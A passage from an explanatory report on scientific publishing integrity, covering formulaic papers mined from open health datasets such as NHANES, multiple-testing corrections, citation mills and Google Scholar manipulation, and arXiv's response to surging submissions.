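or about 108,000 fakes among the 1.86 million biomedical papers of 2023. Only about a third of the flagged papers would be fake.

This estimate is fragile because the rule flags papers from 2023 only slightly more often than it flags genuine ones. If the false-alarm rate were 15% instead of 11.5%, the estimate would fall from 5.8% to 1.6%. The rate could easily be that high for recent papers, because it was measured on genuine papers from 2000 and 2010. A simpler version of the rule flagged 1% of the 2000 papers and 8% of the 2010 papers, which suggests that genuine papers increasingly have the features it looks for. The rule also adds a point if the authors come from a country with many paper-mill retractions, so the score partly depends on where they work.

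### The surge in papers from one health survey

Using free public data avoids the risk that an expert will spot fabricated data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from interviews, physical examinations and laboratory samples of around 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year round. The latest round covers more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the results. Free software packages fetch the data and prepare them for analysis.

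These data suit a simple kind of study, the single-factor paper. The author picks one predictor, such as vitamin D, and one health condition, such as depression, then uses a standard statistical model to test whether the two are associated, usually after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and smoking. Changing either variable gives another paper. Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs, and even if no two were related, around 12,000 pairs would pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance.

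For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched two databases for titles that contained "NHANES" with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". They then read the search results to exclude studies of several factors at once, which left 341 single-factor papers in 147 journals.

| Period | Single-factor NHANES papers |
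|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 4 a year on average |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

At the same pace, 2024 would have ended with about 245. Research on health data as a whole was growing much more slowly. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted 2,535 NHANES papers of all kinds in 2022 and 5,182 in 2024, so the total doubled while the number of single-factor papers grew about sevenfold. Suchak and colleagues' search was narrow, so it probably missed many similar papers with different titles.

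### Testing 28 findings about depression together

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the two variables were unrelated. A test of two unrelated variables therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. A hundred such tests will produce about five, so anyone who runs many tests should demand stronger evidence from each.

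Depression was the most popular condition in the sample, with 28 papers that each reported a significant link to some predictor. None of the 28 corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues did this afterwards, treating the papers as one study with 28 tests. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, and which remains valid when the tests are correlated. It works as follows:

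1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Add up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which comes to about 3.93.
3. Multiply each p-value by 28 × 3.93, or about 110, and divide it by its rank.
4. If a result further down the list ends up with a smaller adjusted value, use that smaller value instead.
5. Keep the findings whose adjusted value is still below 0.05.

| Rank | Predictor | Reported p-value | Multiplier (110 / rank) | Adjusted value |
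|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Triglyceride-glucose index | below 0.001 | 9.2 | 0.004 |
| 13 | Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 8.5 | 0.017 |
| 15 | Muscle mass | 0.008 | 7.3 | 0.059 |
| 19 | Non-HDL cholesterol | 0.023 | 5.8 | 0.133 |
| 23 | Serum vitamin D | 0.032 | 4.8 | 0.153 |
| 28 | Blood pressure | 0.044 | 3.9 | 0.173 |

Only the first 13 of the 28 findings pass. The 14th and 15th have the same p-value and both fail, the 15th narrowly.

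The number of findings that pass depends heavily on the procedure. The older and more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves out the factor of 3.93. It would multiply the largest p-value by 28/28, leaving it at 0.044, so all 28 findings would pass, as expected, since every paper in the list reported a significant result.

The stricter correction gives the same answer as Benjamini–Hochberg would if researchers had tried 110 predictors of depression and published the 28 that worked. Nobody knows how many they actually tried. If they tried 700, inflammatory bowel disease would fail too, with an adjusted value of 0.108, but the twelve strongest findings would still pass. So the strongest associations are very unlikely to be luck, and the evidence for about half of the 28 findings is weak once the other tests are counted, though the correction doesn't show that exactly 15 are false.

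An association can mislead even when it isn't due to chance, and correcting for multiple tests can't detect this kind of error. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers linking low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. A reader who counts papers will still find three for the link and one against it.

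### Why no single paper looks wrong

A reviewer who received one of the 28 depression papers would have seen real government data, a standard method and a p-value below 0.05. The usual signs of fraud, such as copied images or invented measurements, don't arise when the data are genuine. The main problem is how many other tests the same team or other teams ran. The manuscript doesn't mention those tests, so even a careful reviewer could miss the problem.

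A reviewer who knows the survey can notice when a paper uses only some of the available years, which is a warning sign. Suchak and colleagues found that ten of 14 papers on an index of inflammation had done this. Two of the ten linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Ten survey rounds contain 55 different runs of consecutive rounds, which gives an author many chances to find one with a low p-value. There can be honest reasons for using a shorter period, but authors rarely gave any.

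Duplicates are also hard to spot when reading a single manuscript. Maupin and colleagues searched NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 for studies that tested the same predictor against the same condition in the same national population. They found 411 such papers, covering 156 combinations of predictor and condition. Six papers in a single year linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, a measure based on diet and lifestyle. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, or from 0.5% to 3.8% of all NHANES papers. Growth in the field explains some of this, because researchers working separately are more likely to choose the same topic when there are more of them. But the share of duplicates rose nearly eightfold while the number of NHANES papers only doubled, which alone would have roughly doubled the share.

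To test whether language models could produce such duplicates, Maupin and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite published papers into a new one. They asked for different wording, changed the group of people supposedly studied and altered the numbers to match. Each paper took about two hours, including fixing errors by hand. They ran all three through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level at which Maupin and colleagues expected an editor to take notice.

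At $50 an hour, two hours of labour cost $100, a tenth of the lowest paper mill price. But the test covered only three papers, and Maupin and colleagues did not submit them to any journal. They expect that a responsible editor or reviewer would have caught the papers without further work. Still, anyone whose draft fails a similarity check can ask the model to reword it.

### The same pattern in other datasets

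In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets to see whether NHANES was an isolated case. They used OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, to count the papers that named each dataset in the title or abstract, then tested whether each count had risen faster than its past trend would suggest.

Their forecasting method, ARIMA, predicts a series from its own past. In the version they used, each year's expected change depends on the previous year's change and the previous forecast's error. They fitted the model to counts from 2014–2022, before language models could have had much effect, and projected it to 2025. They looked for datasets whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval.

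Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history to model. Of the other 31, nine had paper counts above the forecast interval. If the forecasts were sound and nothing unusual had happened, fewer than one would be expected to exceed it by chance.

| Dataset | What it contains | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics, including deaths | 17.4 times |
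| TriNetX | Patient records from a network of hospitals | 8.0 times |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected side effects of drugs | 5.6 times |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 times |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 times |
| CHARLS | A survey of older people in China | 2.9 times |
| NHANES | Health and nutrition survey of the US population | 2.4 times |
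| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from UK volunteers | 2.3 times |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3 times |

Over the same period, the number of papers using the median dataset grew 1.2-fold, and the number mentioning "genomics", used as a comparison, grew 1.4-fold. Papers using the nine datasets rose from a combined 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025, which allowed for growth of nearly half, was about 11,400, leaving an excess of 11,577 papers.

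A forecast based on nine yearly figures is imprecise, but the excess is too large for this to matter much. If the true trend were 20% higher than the forecast, the excess would still be over 9,000 papers. The makeup of the excess is more uncertain than its size. Some datasets became more useful, and UK Biobank in particular released new data. The total also counts only datasets whose paper counts rose above trend. Papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas, for example, fell by a fifth, so some of the excess may come from researchers who changed datasets.

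The titles suggest that much of the growth is formulaic. The share of CDC WONDER papers with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Most of these papers also used the same software and sequence of steps. In the titles of "genomics" papers, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Authors in China accounted for much of the increase, with their share of papers from the nine datasets rising from 27% to 45%. Spick and colleagues point to differences in career incentives. But an affiliation doesn't prove who wrote a paper, and the pattern isn't confined to China. Pakistan had the largest increase in CDC WONDER papers, from 1 to 553. The growth in TriNetX papers came mostly from US medical schools, often for conferences. TriNetX also requires a paid institutional licence, so papers can be mass-produced even from data that isn't free.

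### How much of the rise is due to AI

Suchak and colleagues and Spick and colleagues observed a rise in papers at about the time language models became popular, but neither group measured whether anyone had used one. Spick and colleagues say that they cannot tell a paper mill from many separate individuals working with a language model, since both produce similar papers. Authors' own statements don't settle whether they used AI either. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts, whereas earlier studies had suggested that 28% to 76% of researchers use it.

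The timing also suggests that AI alone does not explain the increase. In 2022, the number of single-factor NHANES papers rose to 33, about eight times the earlier average and the largest proportional jump in the series, but nearly all of them must have been written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Likelier causes are easy-to-use software for downloading and analysing the data, which was already available, and demand from paper-mill customers. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, also point out that in 2013 researchers described a similar surge of superficial meta-analyses of published genetic studies.

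Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text rather than generating it, to recognise the titles and abstracts of paper-mill products. They trained it on 2,202 retracted papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones. They then used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 9.87% of them. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers grew roughly exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the flagged share exceeded 10% in 2022.

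The model wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in one test and 1% in another. At the higher rate, around 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. Correcting for these errors puts the true share between about 7% and 10%. The training examples also came mostly from papers published after 2010, so the model may have missed older fakes that used different templates, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. Even so, the evidence strongly suggests that mass production was well established in cancer research before ChatGPT.

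The levelling off after 2022 is harder to interpret because Scancar and colleagues cannot distinguish between three possible explanations. Publishers may have become better at stopping these papers, PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent ones, or mills may have replaced their old templates with text from language models, which a detector trained on the templates would miss. In the third case, the problem would have kept growing undetected.

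The most plausible explanation is that templates and ready-made software had already made this kind of paper easy to produce, and language models then removed much of the remaining work, which was the writing. The rapid increase in duplicates after 2022 fits this explanation, as does the order in which publication counts for the different datasets began to surge. Counts for NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease study broke from their trends in 2023 and those for FAERS did so in 2024, while counts for CDC WONDER and TriNetX accelerated most in 2025. But no study has estimated how many of the 11,577 excess papers would exist without language models.

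### What publishers did, and where the papers went

Publishers have responded by raising their requirements. Frontiers had published 29% of the duplicates that Maupin and colleagues found. In July 2024 it began requiring independent evidence to confirm findings from Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic data to look for causes of disease. It extended the rule to all studies of health datasets in May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). One of its journals, *Frontiers in Pharmacology*, published about 30 papers based on FAERS in 2023 and more than 120 in 2024. It has rejected 739 since July 2024.

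The non-profit publisher PLOS also tightened its standards in 2025. Its editors now check whether a study of a public database has a legitimate research question and how old the data are. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) quotes the editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* as saying that the rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%.

Such strict rules cut the chance of acceptance tenfold, from 60% to 6%, but they work less well against an author who keeps resubmitting. If every journal accepted 6% of these papers and each decision were independent, a paper sent to ten journals would have a 46% chance of getting into at least one, and a paper sent to twenty would have a 71% chance. Real decisions are not independent, because a poor paper tends to be rejected everywhere. But most journals have not adopted such strict rules, and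 resubmitting takes an author little effort.

Authors can also move to another dataset. Byrne and Stender predicted in May 2025 that they would do so once they had exhausted NHANES or journals had closed it to them. Publications using the nine datasets began to rise at different times, which fits the prediction that authors would turn to new ones. But Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that authors were abandoning the old ones, so up to 2025 they seem to have been adding datasets more than switching between them. It is too early to judge the effect of the new rules, because many papers published in 2025 were submitted before the rules existed.

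### Whether these papers have some value

Ide and Nakayama doubt that a 94% rejection rate is desirable. Heavy reuse can be a sign of a good dataset, and exploratory studies sometimes find something worth testing properly. They also warn against treating inexperience as fraud, because a weak paper may come from someone still learning. PLOS itself says that rigorous studies of public databases are important for generating hypotheses. The rules may also be harder on honest researchers with few resources, who cannot easily get a second dataset to confirm a result. But in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, calls the policies reasonable and expects them to improve the science.

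The twelve strongest associations in the depression papers survive even a severe correction, which gives some support to defenders of exploratory work. But a single study that tested every predictor at once would have found the same twelve and made clear which results were weak, and it could have shown how the predictors relate to each other. It would also have counted as one paper instead of 28. Spick and colleagues suggest that journals treat simple associations in open data as already available online, and so not worth a paper. Readers would still have the information, but researchers would no longer get credit for publishing it one pair at a time.

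Spick and colleagues recall that genetics, too, once produced large numbers of findings that other researchers could not reproduce. The field responded with much stricter significance thresholds, larger combined analyses and public registration of study plans. These measures worked partly because researchers agreed on what counted as a proper test, but survey research has no agreed number of hypotheses to correct for, as the depression example shows.

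The other option is to restrict the data. UK Biobank makes researchers apply for access to its main dataset and gives each project a number, which shows who is analysing what. Suchak and colleagues want other data providers to do the same. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) argues instead that open data protect against fraud because others can check the results. *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) replies that open datasets also fuel mass production. Both points are correct, but they concern different problems. Openness helps expose invented data, while most of the NHANES papers seem to use real data badly. UK Biobank is also one of the nine datasets, which suggests that an application form is a weak barrier, although many of the UK Biobank papers used summary results that anyone can download.

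Restricting access to NHANES data is largely a theoretical option, because US law requires federal agencies to make their data public by default. In January 2026, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs the survey, acknowledged the "exponential rise" in papers and the concern about AI tools. But NCHS (2026) leaves the integrity of each analysis to the people who carry it out and to its publishers, many of which charge a fee for every paper they accept.

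## Citation counts inflated with generated papers

Counting papers gives the same credit to a paper that nobody uses as to one that changes its field. Counting citations should correct for this, because researchers mostly cite work they found useful. A researcher's citation count is the total number of times papers cite their work. One famous paper can account for most of it, so evaluators often also look at the h-index, the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

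Suppose a researcher's five papers have 20, 9, 5, 4 and 4 citations. The total citation count is 42, and the h-index is 4, because all five papers have at least four citations but only three have five or more. A hundred more citations to the top paper would leave the h-index at 4, but one more to each of the two papers with four would raise it to 5. Deliberately placed citations can therefore raise the h-index much more than the same number arriving at random.

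*On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) cites an analysis in which about 92% of promotion policies mention citation-based indicators. Many evaluators take the numbers from Google Scholar, a free academic search engine that displays them on researchers' profiles. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities to ask how they assess candidates for jobs and promotion. Most respondents consider citations, and over 60% of those who do mainly use Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied, less than 2%, so the survey is a rough guide. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

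### The Granada experiment

People could inflate Google Scholar's citation counts long before language models could write papers. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé used randomly generated papers to make an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, look like one of the most productive scientists in history. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) showed in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* that the counts could be inflated even without a paper generator.

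They wrote a short text, pasted in more from their research group's website, added some figures and ran the result through Google Translate. They then split it into six documents by an invented author, each citing the same 129 papers by members of their group. The work took less than half a day. They put the documents on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), their later account, reports the following changes in the three researchers' profiles, where the i10-index is the number of papers with at least ten citations.

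| Researcher | Citations | h-index | i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

Each cited paper gained six citations, which raised Robinson-García, who had four papers on the list, to an h-index of 4. Delgado López-Cózar gained 435 citations but rose only from 15 to 17, because most went to papers that were already well above the threshold or remained below it. An h-index of 15 requires at least 15² = 225 citations among the top 15 papers, and an h-index of 17 requires at least 17² = 289 among the top 17, so someone with at least 17 papers never needs more than 64 extra citations to get from 15 to 17.

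The three researchers deleted the documents on 17 May, but the citations were still on their profiles when they published the experiment on 29 May. Google removed the citations two days later. An earlier test document, which the researchers had not mentioned publicly, stayed in Google's records for several more weeks. This suggests that Google was responding to the publicity and had not detected the fakes itself.

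### Citation mills and an invented author

A citation mill is a business that sells citations to a client's work. Ibrahim and colleagues found one while examining 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles. They searched for authors whose yearly citations had suddenly risen at least tenfold, and kept the 114 who had at least 18 citations from a single paper. They then compared five of the most extreme cases with five authors who had similar fields, career lengths and citation counts.

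In their peak year, the suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus, which covers only selected journals, than in Google Scholar. The comparison authors had 43% fewer. For each suspicious author, the researchers also examined the ten papers that cited them most. Of these 50 papers, 18 listed the author's work in the bibliography but never cited it in the main text.

The researchers found a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster" and, posing as an invented academic, paid $300 for 50 citations. The seller also offered 100 for $500. Within 40 days, five published papers had cited the invented academic's work on fake news. Four of them were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. The five papers also contained blocks of citations to other people's work, which suggests that the seller fills several orders at once.

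The invented academic already had a publication record of 20 articles written by ChatGPT. The articles cited only one another and other supposed works by the same author. Ibrahim and colleagues posted them on three sites for preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Authorea and OSF approved them after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them instantly. A fourth site, arXiv, required an institutional email address or another scientist's endorsement to open an account.

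Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked them 36th among researchers who listed "Fake News" as an interest. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce exactly these citation figures. Google Scholar also counted citations to nonexistent papers listed in the references. Authorea deleted its copies of the papers after two weeks, but the citations remained.

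To see how common such patterns are, Ibrahim and colleagues devised the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite an author at least n times. They multiplied it by the share of the author's citations that came from those papers. If 40 papers each cite an author at least 40 times and supply a tenth of the author's citations, the adjusted score is 4. In a database that stopped updating in 2021, 485 scientists scored 5 or more, and these cases mostly predate ChatGPT. Four scientists whose misconduct had already become public also scored 5 or more, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. A high score is a warning sign but does not prove misconduct.

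### Generated papers on ResearchGate

ResearchGate is a social network where academics share papers. In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) describe a cluster of suspicious papers there on AI and cybersecurity, their own field. Many were dated February 2025. The papers had similar wording and almost identical reference lists, reported no experiments, and often named authors with no trace elsewhere. Al-Sinani and Mitchell concluded from reading the papers that AI had probably written many of them.

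Citations from these papers significantly raised one academic's Google Scholar metrics. Al-Sinani and Mitchell name the academic but say the benefit may be entirely accidental, since they do not know why the papers were created. Any involvement by the academic is only alleged.

They also tested ResearchGate by uploading a paper written by ChatGPT, with two notices in the text that it was an AI-generated experiment. It cited at least three of the suspicious papers, whose citation counts rose within 24 hours. With one paper and no comparison group, they could not rule out other causes. ResearchGate had not removed the paper by the time they wrote up the test.

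In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) studied the practice on a larger scale, collecting 2,988 papers from five accounts they suspected of selling citations. They estimated that about 1,000 of these served to boost someone's citation count. They also found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 22 of their 27 ResearchGate citations (81%) from such groups, and another had received 224 of 436 (51%).

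The same method found 309 groups among almost 35,000 genuine physics papers, or about 9 per thousand papers, compared with 80 per thousand on ResearchGate. The comparison is imperfect because both datasets were incomplete. The physics data lacked citations to papers outside the collection, and Erdoğan and colleagues captured only about a quarter of the ResearchGate references and citations, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the missing part.

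Being cited in these papers doesn't prove that someone paid for it. In a 2026 case, a data scientist found a reworded copy of her team's preprint under the names of six nonexistent people. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that she and her colleagues traced 15 fake preprints on the server SSRN that cited the same conference paper. That paper's author denied any involvement and said he had reported the fakes himself. SSRN has since removed all 15. The researchers who exposed the network acknowledge that someone could also plant citations to discredit a colleague. Penalties are difficult to use because the person who gains from a citation may not have arranged it.

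### What language models changed

Smarsly ran another test on Google Scholar in 2025. A colleague wrote two papers with help from GPT-4.5, and 125 of their 225 references were to Smarsly's work. After Google Scholar indexed both papers, Smarsly's citation count rose from 2,555 to 2,715, though some of the new citations were unrelated to the test. The h-index stayed at 27. The table compares this test with the others.

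| Test | How the researchers made the text | Documents | Planted citations per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues | Copying and machine translation | 6 | 129 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | ChatGPT | 20 | 19 |
| Al-Sinani and Mitchell | ChatGPT | 1 | at least 3 |
| Smarsly | ChatGPT, then human revision | 2 | about 63 |

The crudest documents produced the most citations per document. Google Scholar counted the references, and the quality of the text made no visible difference. Writing was never a large expense. At $50 an hour, four hours of work on the Granada documents would have cost $200, or about 26 cents for each of the 774 planted citations. The citation mill charged $6 per citation. As with paper mills, most of the price must therefore be for something other than text, presumably publication in a journal and the seller's profit.

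Language models have probably made more difference to how real the fakes look to a person who glances at them. Several co-authors of the Granada group noticed the strange new citations and asked about them. The ChatGPT articles got through moderation at two preprint servers, and a reworded copy of a real preprint looks like research because the original was research. The timing of the ResearchGate uploads also suggests that language models had some effect. The papers on the five accounts from before about 2022 seem to be mostly genuine work by other people, which the account holders uploaded later to claim co-authorship. From 2022, the account holders began publishing several papers a month, many with co-authors whom Erdoğan and colleagues could not trace.

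Cheap text could also weaken the best method of detection, which is to look for authors who get unusually many of their citations from a few papers. Ibrahim and colleagues found one scientist with 2,025 citations in a single year, exactly 45 from each of 45 papers. As papers get cheaper to produce, mills have less reason to concentrate citations in a few of them, so the pattern may become fainter. It was still easy to see on ResearchGate in 2026, perhaps because the sellers had little fear of being caught. No study has measured how much inflated citations have increased since language models arrived.

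### Invented references are a separate problem

Language models also cite papers that do not exist. In Retraction Watch's *Publisher blacklists authors after preprint cites made-up studies* (2023), a butterfly researcher describes asking a chatbot for recent papers on the species he studies. It gave him ten plausible references, but only one was real. An author who copies such a list without checking it is careless, but may not intend to raise anyone's citation count.

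The largest check for invented references is *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined 97.1 million references in papers from PubMed Central, an open archive, and used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting errors. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold in three years, according to figures in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

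| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if every paper flagged in 2023 was flagged by mistake, the same error rate would account for only a tenth of those flagged in 2026. Language models seem the obvious cause, although Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that they amplified an older weakness in how references spread.

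These references to nonexistent papers have little effect on citation counts. They make up about one in 24,000 of the references checked and usually benefit nobody, although Google Scholar has counted some. The audit therefore measures careless or dishonest referencing and provides little evidence about deliberate inflation.

The two problems also need different checks. Topaz and colleagues recommend verifying references automatically before peer review, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Software can do this with little effort by looking up each cited paper in a database. But the 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought pointed to documents that anyone could find online, so a check for existence alone would have passed them. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association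 ALPSP, calls citation mills inherently harder to identify than invented references, because their papers often look normal and editors have to judge intent from little evidence.

### Curated databases and the response

Scopus and Web of Science choose which journals to index, while Google Scholar uses software that collects almost anything formatted like a research paper. Selecting journals removes much of the inflation that is easiest to produce. At the rates Ibrahim and colleagues found, a suspicious author with 1,000 citations in Google Scholar would have about 40 in Scopus, while a comparison author would have 570.

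The reliability of a curated database depends on the journals it accepts. The citation mill advertised 22 journals and said that Scopus covered 14 of them. Sabel and colleagues describe how paper mills have also offered editors a "citation booster" as a bribe, promising to cite the editor's journal in their other fake papers. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024) identified 139 papers that contained typical chatbot phrases and did not declare AI use. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, but 19 were in indexed ones. The search could not detect generated papers without such phrases.

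In *Features and signals in precocious citation impact*, Ioannidis (2025) looked for gaming within Scopus. He counted authors who joined the most-cited scientists, roughly the top 2% of their subfield, within five years of their first publication. The count rose from 28 in 2019 to 66 in 2023, though it was 67 in 2020, which he treats as an anomaly. Some of these authors may simply be brilliant, but as a group they had more signs of manipulation, such as very high self-citation rates, than other top-cited scientists.

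One of these signs is a low ratio of citations to the square of the h-index. The ratio cannot fall below 1, and a value under 2.45 suggests that someone may have placed citations where they would raise the h-index most. Indiscriminate inflation raises the ratio. In the Granada experiment, Delgado López-Cózar's ratio rose from 3.8 to 4.5, so this test would have missed the manipulation.

Google Scholar's numbers still seem informative for most researchers. *Iranian Scientometrics; Dataset on universities, professors and articles* cites comparisons in which Google Scholar's rankings of scholars correlated at about 0.88 to 0.93 with those from Scopus. But a high correlation across thousands of people does little to protect a hiring committee when one of its five candidates has bought citations.

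Researchers have repeatedly asked Google for more transparency. The Granada team wanted profiles to separate self-citations from the rest, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggested showing how concentrated an author's citations are and letting users filter them by source. Google Scholar still had limited quality control in 2026, according to Smarsly. Evaluators have been advised not to rely on a single number since at least the 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, but citation indicators remain common in promotion rules.

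Switching to a curated database also lowers the citation counts of honest researchers. The comparison authors had 43% fewer citations in Scopus, and the drop is likely to be greater in fields that publish outside the journals it covers. Grischa Liebel, one of the computer scientists who exposed the 2026 preprint network, told Retraction Watch that in his field, where conference papers matter as much as journal articles, the accurate count is somewhere between the Scopus and Google Scholar figures.

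## Peer review and preprint servers under a flood of submissions

Publication and citation counts depend on someone deciding what counts as a paper. At journals and conferences, much of that work is done by peer reviewers, researchers in the same field who read a manuscript, point out its faults and recommend whether to accept it. Acceptance then becomes a proxy for quality. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) notes that one paper in a prominent journal can put a young scientist on track for funding and promotion, even though the decision to accept it may be very subjective.

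Reviewers are the same scientists who are under pressure to publish, and they are almost never paid to review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is original research of interest to the field, but they don't peer-review it. This check takes far less time than a review, but someone has to do it for every submission.

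Peer review and preprint moderation both relied on papers being slow to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. That limit has largely gone. The blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) cites a researcher who took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, using an OpenAI writing tool.

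### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth went from about 10% a year to about 40%. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every 4.5 papers.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but it objects to "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies that authors have split into several papers, and dense AI-written text (quoted in Gault, 2026).

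Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, below the recent trend of almost 3% a month. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

The rule will probably have a small effect on the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's record without breaking the rule. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the rule applies to whoever submits a paper, not to its co-authors, so large groups can take turns submitting.

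The cap could still help moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. If the cap stops those authors, moderators may save a lot of time even while total submissions grow.

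Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit. The objection has some merit for very productive groups, but the limit allows 24 papers a year, which is more than most researchers write in their first decade.

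Growth also varies widely by field. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi. In theoretical high-energy physics, the mathematician Peter Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, found a rise of only about 13% when he counted papers by original submission date. He had earlier thought submissions had doubled around December 2025, and Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, confirmed his counts, which included a rise from 780 papers in December 2024 to 1,192 a year later. But those counts came from a search that dated each paper by its latest revision, which moves older papers into recent months.

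### AI-written survey papers

Survey papers are especially easy to generate. They summarise existing research and need no experiments, so a language model can draft one from published work. They can also attract many citations, which gives authors another reason to produce them.

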